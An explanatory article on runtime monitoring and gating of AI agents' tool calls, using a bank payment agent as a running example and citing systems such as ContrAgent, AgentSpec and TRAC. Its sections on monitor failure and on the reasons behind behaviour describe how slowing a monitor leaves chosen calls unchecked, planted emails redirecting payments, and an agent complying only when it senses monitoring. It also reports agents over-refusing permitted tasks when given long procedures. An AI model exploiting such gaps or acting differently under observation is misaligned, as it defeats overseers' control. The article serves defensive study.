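In Ferrando's experiment on incident response, the temporal monitor and the report checker together stopped all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. In another test, the temporal monitor received the requests to send reports but not the approvals, which happened in a different part of the software, so it blocked both legitimate reports. The requests were fixed in advance, so the experiment tests the connection between agent and monitor, not how often a real agent would attempt something unsafe.

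### Attempts and effects

A rule can refer to attempts or to effects, and a blocked transfer is still an attempt. For example, the gate might block a transfer that the agent requested without approval, and the agent might try again after the customer approves.

| Event | Monitor that records attempts | Gate that checks completed effects |
|---|---|---|
| transfer requested without approval | violated | block |
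| customer approves | still violated | record the approval |
| same transfer requested again | still violated | allow |

Both results are correct. The agent did make an unapproved request, and nothing later can change that. But if the software blocks every call while the verdict is "violated", the agent can never make another payment, even one the customer has approved. Ferrando therefore recommends a gate that checks only the current request, using the relevant history. A separate monitor can keep the record of attempts for auditors.

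The gate has to record approvals and revocations, but it must not record a blocked transfer as completed. If a rule permits three refunds per session, a blocked refund shouldn't use up one of them. Some rules do need to count failed attempts, such as a limit on wrong passwords.

Stopping the whole task after one blocked request can also be sensible. If the bank agent tried to pay an account that appears only in a stranger's email, the email may still be influencing its other actions. The bank could end that session and start a new one without the email. If the request was blocked only because an approval was missing, asking the customer for it would be enough.

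### When the monitor itself fails

Monitors crash, lose events and miss deadlines, so the software needs a policy for calls that receive no verdict. A *fail-open* gate lets them through, and a *fail-closed* gate blocks them.

Suppose the agent makes 50,000 calls a day and the monitor misses its deadline on 0.1% of them. A fail-closed gate blocks those 50 calls, most of them probably harmless. A fail-open gate lets them through unchecked. If the missed deadlines were random, a violation would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of going unchecked. But an attacker who can slow the monitor down, perhaps with a very long message, can choose which calls go unchecked. Ferrando's proof therefore requires a fail-closed gate.

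Failing closed is usually better for payments, because a late payment is easier to correct than a stolen one. The bank might prefer to fail open for lookups of past transactions. If an agent is repairing a hospital's servers, blocking the repair could do more harm than letting it proceed unchecked. A fail-closed gate can also cause the system to break rules that require action, such as paying within 30 days.

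The effects of a lost event last longer than those of a missed deadline. If the record of a revocation is lost, the monitor keeps treating the old approval as valid, and its later verdicts look normal. AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of sync after an event is lost. The bank then has to rebuild the monitor's record from a reliable log before it can trust the gate again.

### Two systems that gate tool calls

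*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. For the bank, the trigger could be a transfer, the condition an amount above $10,000, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. The paper includes implementations for agents that run code, for robots and for autonomous driving.

*AgentSpec* can also respond to a violation by having the agent re-examine its own behaviour. This offers much weaker protection than a confirmation page because the same model that proposed the action also reviews it, and an email that misled the model once may mislead it again.

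In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a contract might assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent stays within the authorised refund limit. If the assumption fails, the monitor doesn't attribute a violation to the agent.

Before each call, ContrAgent adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace and updates its contracts. If the call would permanently violate a contract, ContrAgent removes it from the copy. It can then block the call, replace it with a safer one or refer it to a person. The agent receives a short explanation, such as that it must call `check_policy` first.

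ContrAgent can also require a particular next action, such as a confirmation after each refund. It reminds the agent and rejects every other call, but it can't force the agent to confirm. Schneider describes the same limit for a seller who has been paid. A monitor can forbid everything except delivery, but the seller can still choose to do nothing. When an obligation has no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still hasn't taken the required action.

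Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The tasks include both requests that the procedure permits and requests that it forbids. They ran the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used 40 tasks per area.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
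| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Without a safeguard, the median task took about two seconds. Putting the procedure in the prompt worked badly when the procedure was long. With ten or more conditions, the agent refused so often that it completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent stopped 98%.

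SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit tree of conditions, and the contracts are translations of those trees. The experiment therefore shows that the gate enforces correct rules well. A bank that starts from a long policy manual would also have to turn that manual into correct rules.

A second test replayed AgentDojo's recordings of 22 models. ContrAgent blocks a call that changes something if the call's target, such as an account number, came from a tool's output, the user never mentioned that target, and the task doesn't require it. Blocking these calls reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and caused false positives in 0.8% of cases. For GPT-4o under the main attack, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 72.6%. The check took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

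This false positive rate is far below the 24% of harmless banking runs that the general payee rule flagged. Much of the difference is probably because ContrAgent takes the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution to each task, and a real bank has no such solution for a customer's request. Xiao and colleagues also report a version with which only 0.79% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, but they tested it on the same attacks they had used to derive its contracts.

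The replay counts an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, although a live agent might then try another route or ask the user. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task or changed what it told the user.

The delay a gate adds is probably too small to affect whether a bank uses one. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded tool call took 0.3 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.6 with one and 1.2 with eight. Those monitors returned an answer immediately, so a real monitor would add its own computing time. Having a language model review each call takes much longer.

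### Shields and fallback controllers

Blocking a command doesn't stop a moving car. For example, a car might have to stay more than 5 m from an obstacle. If it is travelling at 10 m/s and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 10 m to stop, so a monitor that applies the brakes only when the distance reaches 5 m is too late.

A *shield* checks whether an action leaves a safe way to continue. To shield a self-driving car, for example, engineers first build a model of the car and its surroundings. They use the model to compute the set of safe states, which are those from which the car can keep obeying a safety rule forever. During the drive, the shield permits only actions that keep the car in this set.

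Suppose the car is 22 m from a stationary obstacle, and its controller chooses a new action every half second. For each action, the shield calculates how far from the obstacle the car would stop if it took that action for half a second and then braked fully.

| Proposed action for half a second | Distance covered, including full braking afterwards | Final distance | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate by 2 m/s² | 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m | 4.65 m | replaces the action |
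| keep the same speed | 5 + 10 = 15 m | 7 m | allows it |
| brake fully | 10 m | 12 m | allows it |

None of the three actions breaks the rule within the half second, but accelerating is unsafe because it would make a later violation unavoidable.

A *fallback controller* uses the same reasoning but takes over the driving. A complex main controller, perhaps a neural network, normally steers the car. A monitor checks whether the main controller's next command would leave the simpler fallback enough room. If not, the monitor discards the command and switches to the fallback. Engineers have to verify only the fallback, the monitor and the switch between the controllers, which is much easier than verifying the main controller.

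The proof resembles Ferrando's. If the backup can keep the car safe now, and the monitor permits only commands after which the backup can still do so, then the car stays safe at every step. The proof assumes that the model includes the worst the car and its surroundings might do, that the sensors are accurate enough, and that the switch happens on time.

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 2.5 m/s every second. In the example, keeping the same speed would then require 25 m, but the obstacle is only 22 m away. Because its model is wrong, the shield would allow the action, and the car would hit the obstacle. Engineers can assume weak brakes from the start, but the shield would then force the car to keep a longer distance on dry roads too.

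A bank agent can often use a simpler fallback and leave the money where it is. But this fails if a payment is due. There is also no reliable model of customers and attackers that could be used to compute safe states for every task.

### Sampling what an agent might do next

A gate also can't help when the violation is a failure to act. In the cooking game that Alamdari and colleagues used, the agent breaks the knife rule if it takes the knife and hasn't cut anything four steps later. There may be no bad call to block. The time to intervene is before the agent takes the knife, which requires predicting the violation.

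An extended version of TRAC, their monitor, makes this prediction by sampling. At each step, it has the model generate several possible continuations, three steps long, and checks each against the rules. The estimated risk is the share of continuations with a violation. If two of ten continuations break a rule, the estimate is 20%. Above a chosen threshold, the software intervenes in one of three ways:

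- It has the agent propose five outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt, which states in English what the agent still has to do to satisfy the rule.
- It lets another copy of the model choose the action. This copy has instructions to obey the rules but no instructions to complete the task.

Each method ran 40 times in each of the three text-based environments. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, though by varying amounts, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. Even if the interventions had no effect, at least one of the three interventions would come out below the baseline about three times in four by chance, so the improvement across all combinations is stronger evidence than the improvement in any one.

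The estimate assumes that the samples resemble what the agent will do. Small samples miss rare violations. If the true risk is 10%, five independent samples contain no violation 59% of the time. The estimate also assumes that no new input arrives. If the bank agent hasn't read an email yet, the estimate can't include the effect of an instruction planted in it.

None of the three interventions guarantees compliance. All five proposed outputs may break the rule, and a model can fail to follow a reminder. An ordinary gate would still have to check the action the agent finally chooses.

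### Learning a model of the agent

*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the risk of a violation from earlier runs, without generating new continuations. It represents the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. The software intervenes when the predicted risk is too high.

Suppose that after the bank agent reads an invoice, it asks for approval in 90% of cases, checks the transactions again in 8% and pays without approval in 2%. After checking the transactions, it is back where it started, and after asking for approval it always waits for the answer. The probability v of an eventual unapproved payment then satisfies

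v = 0.08v + 0.02,

so v = 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. If the threshold is 1%, the software intervenes whenever the agent reaches this state. But the state doesn't distinguish an honest invoice from a planted instruction, so both receive the same estimate. To separate them, the designers would have to include the source of the account number in the state.

*ProbGuard* reports experiments with robots and autonomous driving, in which intervening early improved safety and preserved performance on the task.

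*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the model while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. A probabilistic model checker then calculates quantities such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps. In the paper's example, an agent repairs software. A person can step in if the probability that the agent never writes a fix is high. If the expected number of steps is very large, the agent may be stuck in a loop.

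AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani doesn't measure whether it makes agents safer. Developers have to define the states by hand. AgentGuard's estimate of success is also optimistic, because it uses the maximum probability, which assumes the agent always makes the best available choice.

Both methods assume that the states contain everything relevant to the next move and that future behaviour resembles past behaviour. If the model uses only observed frequencies, it assigns zero probability to anything that has never happened, so it would predict zero risk from a new kind of attack.

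Updating the model improves its estimates, but slowly. Suppose the model has recorded 10,000 cases, 2% of them with an unapproved payment. Then the bank installs a new version of the agent, which skips the approval half the time. After 100 more cases, the estimate is (200 + 50) / 10,100, or about 2.5%. Giving recent cases more weight would speed this up, but the estimates would vary more by chance.

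### Conformal prediction for signals

For numerical signals, *conformal prediction* can put a guaranteed margin around almost any forecast. Suppose a neural network predicts the robustness of the car's distance rule for the next few seconds, which is the smallest margin over 5 m. Let ρ̂ be the prediction and ρ the true value. The engineers record n test drives and calculate for each one how much the prediction was too optimistic, ρ̂ − ρ. They sort these errors and take the one at position

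⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error C. On a new drive, ρ is at least ρ̂ − C with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 99 test drives and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. Suppose it is 1.2 m. If the network predicts a margin of 2 m, the lower bound is 0.8 m and the car can continue. If it predicts 0.9 m, the lower bound is −0.3 m and the fallback controller should take over. The method needs at least 19 test drives for this level of confidence. The network doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one produces a large C and many unnecessary interventions.

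The guarantee assumes that the new drive is exchangeable with the test drives, meaning that every order of the drives was equally likely. It also holds only on average over drives. If one drive in twenty is at night, the prediction could fail on every night drive and the 95% would still be correct. The guarantee covers only one prediction per drive, so a monitor that makes 50 needs a larger margin to keep the 95% for all of them together. It can, for example, allow each prediction an error probability of 0.1%, which requires at least 999 test drives.

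If the engineers recorded all their drives in summer, the guarantee doesn't apply in snow. They can record new drives in snow and recalculate C, but until then the monitor still uses 1.2 m. The interventions can also change the driving conditions. If the car brakes early after each warning, the drivers behind it may react differently from those in the test drives, and the errors recorded in those drives may no longer be representative.

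## What a clean verdict does not show

Suppose the bank's monitor checks every payment for a year and never reports a violation of the approval rule. The bank can conclude that its agent behaved acceptably only if the rule expresses what the bank meant and covers the harms it cares about, and the log is complete and accurate. To decide whether to trust the agent with more money next year, the bank also needs to know why the agent complied, which a record of its behaviour may not show.

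### From an English rule to a formula

People write most rules in English first, and Alamdari and colleagues expect software to translate many of them into LTL. One of their sample rules for customer service is to always greet the customer warmly and give an agent identification number before any further conversation. Let `greet` be true for messages that contain the greeting, `id` for messages that contain the number, and `other` for messages with further conversation. Three plausible translations of this rule give different verdicts.

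| Formula | Greeting and number in one message, then conversation | Greeting and number in separate messages, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| `¬other U (greet ∧ id)` | satisfied | violated |
| `(¬other U greet) ∧ (¬other U id)` | satisfied | satisfied |
| `G(¬other U (greet ∧ id))` | violated | violated |

The last formula comes from translating "always" as G. It requires the agent to repeat the greeting and the number in every later message. A parser would accept all three formulas, because each has valid syntax. A manager who knows the policy could choose among them by judging the two sample conversations, without reading LTL.

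Language models often write formal statements that are correct in form but wrong in meaning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites several measurements of this from other people's studies. Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company.

- In Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, 89.5% of one agent's graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. At least 29% therefore passed the compiler and still misstated the claim.
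- In Verus, a tool for verifying programs, specifications by language models left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Judge models missed a quarter of these failures.
- In TLA+, a language for describing systems, models' specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

None of these figures measures how well models translate English rules into LTL. The bank's rules are much shorter than a specification of a whole system, so models may do better on them. But the bank can't take a formula's correct syntax as evidence that it matches the English rule, and a second model's approval would be only moderately reassuring.

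### Rules that hold without testing anything

A statement can also be true because its condition never applies. Tolmach and Klaus describe a translator that was given a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step becomes provable. The study behind this example found such errors in every specially trained translator it tested, and the translators that handled correct statements best made the most errors of this kind.

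The rule `G(send_money → O approved)` can also *hold vacuously*. Suppose a software update renames the payment tool to `transfer_funds`, and nobody changes the labelling function. Then `send_money` is false at every step, so the part in brackets is true at every step, even when the agent pays without approval. The monitor reports no violation, just as it would for an agent that always waits for approval.

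To detect this, the bank can also check `G ¬send_money`. If that formula holds for a week in which customers' money left their accounts, the approval rule checked no transfers that week. A count, as in "no violation in 412 transfers", is more informative still. Neither check helps if the update adds a second payment tool and keeps the first, because the count would still look normal. To cover that case, the bank could use each tool to make an unapproved transfer between two of its own test accounts and confirm that an alarm follows.

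### When the system and the specification differ

Many engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate, write specifications in TLA+, which describes a system by its variables and the actions that may change them. In trace-checking, they record a program's changes of state and test whether the specification allows that sequence. A program conforms if the specification allows every behaviour the program can produce. Each trace tests only one of those behaviours, so a passing trace does not show that the program conforms.

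*Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes a failed attempt to check a database's logs against a specification. MongoDB's database keeps copies of its data on several servers, one of which is the leader. In 2020, Davis and a colleague ran about 300 existing tests and a randomised one on three servers, and compared the logs with a specification the company already had. The logs never matched the specification. In the real program, the old leader steps down before the new one takes over, but the specification treats both changes as a single action. Davis and his colleague knew about this simplification and tried to correct for it in the script that processed the logs, but they gave up after ten weeks without succeeding.

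Another colleague worked on a different MongoDB product, whose rules for merging conflicting edits took up about 1,000 lines of C++. He translated these rules into TLA+ by hand in two weeks and generated 4,913 tests from the specification. The tests covered every branch of the code, while the handwritten tests had covered 21%. He also found an infinite loop in the algorithm. His specification followed the code closely, which probably explains much of the difference between the two projects.

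Even a specification that starts out close to the code can become outdated. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), an account by the testing company Antithesis, discusses etcd-raft, a widely used library that lets servers agree on a leader. The library's repository contains a TLA+ model made for trace-checking, but it no longer matches the library. The Raft protocol itself has a correctness proof, but many implementations change the protocol's assumptions or add unproved features, and some of these changes have introduced bugs.

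One response is to keep comparing the program with its specification after release. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built a tool called FETCh to do this. The company's own account, *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026), reports that FETCh continuously checks production behaviour against TLA+ specifications and uncovered a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. This is evidence that such checks can find something new, though a single bug doesn't show how often they do. After each mismatch, engineers still have to work out whether the program or the specification is wrong.

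Checks in production still need good rules. In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues describe how Datadog used coding agents to build large systems under automatic checks. They concede that when invariants, the conditions that must always hold, are incomplete, they "can produce automated confidence in incorrect behavior". They use production data to find such gaps and improve the checks.

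Drift is harder to notice in the bank's case than it was at MongoDB. The MongoDB specification described every permitted action, so any step it didn't include made the check fail. The bank's approval rule forbids only one thing, and any event it doesn't cover passes. If the bank's software drifts away from that rule, the check will probably still return a clean verdict.

### Harms in the content

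Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify." The bank can write rules only for harms that someone has thought of, and some of those harms do not depend on the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues recall that Air Canada was held responsible in 2024 for false statements by its chatbot. A false reply can come at the same point in a sequence of events as a true one. Similarly, an email to a known colleague can be harmless if it contains a meeting time but a privacy leak if it contains a customer's medical history. Most of the unsafe records in R-Judge involve harms of this kind.

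A classifier could supply the missing proposition. The rule for advice would be `G ¬misleading`, but the verdict would then depend almost entirely on the classifier. The logic contributes more to a rule such as `G(personal_data_sent → O consent)`, where the verdict also depends on whether consent came first.

The bank also has to consider how often a cleared reply is misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are misleading, and the classifier misses 30% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 70 misleading replies and 198 acceptable ones. Of the 9,732 replies it clears, 30 are misleading, or about one in 320, compared with one in 100 before the check. That is a real improvement, but 30 customers still received misleading advice. A stricter classifier would miss fewer misleading replies but flag more acceptable ones for staff to read.

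Some content can't be judged from the conversation alone. To check whether a reply about refunds is true, the classifier needs the company's current refund policy, and someone has to keep its copy up to date.

### Events that never reach the log

An action outside the instrumented software leaves no event in the log, and some of these actions may happen at another company. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. The relevant data are spread across organisations that don't share them. If the bank's agent passes the credit check to another firm's agent, the bank's log may contain only the request and the answer. The other agent could obtain a report without the client's consent, and the bank's monitor would have no event to check.

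The bank's accounts provide an independent record of payments. If the accounts list 412 outgoing transfers and the agent's log lists 409, three transfers took another route or went unrecorded. Many other actions, such as reading a file, have no such independent record.

Complete logs can be hard to produce even inside one program. MongoDB's servers do many things at once, and Davis and his colleague needed a month to get a server to record all the relevant variables at a single moment. They worried that their changes to the program had made it too different from the real one.

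A method by Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, works with partial logs. The engineer records some of the variables, and a model checker looks for values of the others that make the trace legal. If x is the recorded part, y the unrecorded part and B the set of allowed behaviours, the trace passes if

∃y (x, y) ∈ B.

When a monitor accepts incomplete logs, a clean verdict means that at least one acceptable explanation of the log exists. Suppose the bank's log records that a customer approved a payment but omits the payee. A transfer to an attacker would pass, because the approval might have been for the attacker's account. In 2020, Davis and his colleague had considered checking partial logs but feared that this would miss bugs. A stricter monitor would pass a log only if every possible value of the missing data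 were acceptable, and would leave the other cases undecided. It would never pass a violation because of missing data, but many of the bank's payments would get no verdict. Cirstea and colleagues point out that trace-checking reveals discrepancies but doesn't guarantee that a program is correct, even if its specification is.

### Events from several machines

If customers approve payments on one server and another server sends the money, the monitor has to combine two logs. The MongoDB engineers merged three logs by timestamp. They could ignore differences between clocks because all three servers ran on the same machine. Live systems rarely run all their servers on one machine.

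In the next example, the clock on the approval server is 0.3 seconds slow.

| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| transfer | 10:00:00.0 | 10:00:00.0 |
| approval | 10:00:00.2 | 09:59:59.9 |

If the clock that timestamps approvals is slow, the merged log can show a customer's approval before a payment that the agent actually made first, so the monitor reports no violation. If the clock is fast, the monitor could raise a false alarm over a properly approved payment.

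If every clock is within ε of the true time, two timestamps from different machines establish the order of events only if they differ by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.3 seconds, the timestamps in the table are too close together, so a monitor that accounts for clock error would leave the verdict undecided. For the approval rule, the monitor only has to check whether some approval certainly came before the transfer. It shouldn't try every possible order, because even ten events on each of two machines can interleave in 184,756 ways.

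The bank can avoid relying on clocks by using messages. Suppose the approval server creates an unpredictable number when the customer approves, and the payment server records that number with the transfer. The approval must then have come first, whatever the timestamps are. Davis similarly concluded that if he started his own project again, he would model easily observed events, such as network messages, instead of each server's internal state.

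### Altered logs and planted content

Someone with access to a stored log could delete a revocation or add an approval. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th event and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. If someone deletes the fiftieth event, the stored fingerprints no longer match the events from that point on.

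An intruder who can rewrite the entire log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the bank has to send copies to someone else, such as an auditor. If it sends one every hour, the intruder can still alter entries made since the last copy without being detected. Kekatos and colleagues mention that some designs for agents in physical systems already include tamper-evident records.

The fingerprints protect an entry only after the software has written it. They can't show that an event was never recorded or that an entry was false when it was written. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted content can mislead a monitor that relies on its log being accurate. Accepting data only from the result of a genuine lookup prevented this in the case they tested.

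### The reasons behind the behaviour

Because a monitor treats the agent as a black box, two agents that produce the same trace get the same verdict, even if they acted for different reasons.

Suppose two agents each pay a supplier's invoice after the customer approves it. One checks the account number against past transactions before paying. The other follows any payment instruction it finds in the inbox, and so far every instruction has been genuine. Their logs may be identical until someone plants an email with a fraudulent instruction. An agent that complies with the specification only when it detects signs of monitoring would also have a clean log as long as those signs were present.

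A violation doesn't show the agent's motive either. The agent may have misread a message, or the record of an approval may have been lost. MongoDB's traces failed their check even though the program was changing leaders as its engineers intended.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor could also read that text. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for checking such reasoning for signs of unsafe plans. A labelling function could turn those signs into a proposition such as `plans_to_skip_approval`, and the monitor might then raise an alarm before the tool call. But the written reasoning is another output of the model, and it may omit or misstate what led to the action. Alamdari and colleagues cite research on when such text is reliable enough for oversight. The bank would get more direct evidence of what influenced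 a payment by comparing runs on two inboxes that differ only in a stranger's email.

### The cost of logging and review

Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to record every model call, reasoning step and tool call in a large deployment. They recommend logging selectively and monitoring the riskiest uses most closely. An agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meetings.

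Operators of computer networks may record one packet in 1,000. A bank can't sample events this way to check that each transfer was approved first. If it kept one event in 1,000 at random, it would have only a one in 1,000 chance of recording any given unapproved transfer. Of the approved transfers it recorded, 999 in 1,000 would look like violations because their approvals were missing. Sampling whole sessions preserves the order of events but can still miss rare violations. If 20 sessions in a year contain a violation and the bank keeps a random 5% of all sessions, it has a 36% chance of keeping none of the 20.

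The bank could also keep only the events that its rules mention. But if an investigator later asks a question that the rules don't cover, the bank may have discarded the events needed to answer it.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations at first added 23% to the computation needed to run its models, and later about 1%. The overhead fell because a light check ran on all traffic and only what it flagged went on to more intensive analysis. This setup misses any violation that the light check doesn't flag.

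People then have to review the alarms. Tether flagged 2.3% of harmless runs in one test collection. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless runs a day would trigger 230 false alarms, which would take about 38 hours to review at ten minutes each. Srikumar and Nguyen add that the work takes expertise, since a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory. They also cite a 71% burnout figure for computer security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day.

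Some people would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that restrictions work only against failures someone predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. This is a good argument for keeping logs and having people examine them, but a weaker one for formal rules, because someone has to predict a failure before writing a rule against it.

### Logging duties in the EU

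The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires that these systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use such a system must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months.

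These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a bank's loan software would normally be covered. Moving money does not by itself put an agent that pays invoices on the list.

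The Act does not require rules in a formal language or a monitor that checks logs against them. It also doesn't require the fields a temporal rule would need, so a log could meet the legal duty and still lack the number that connects a payment to its approval.
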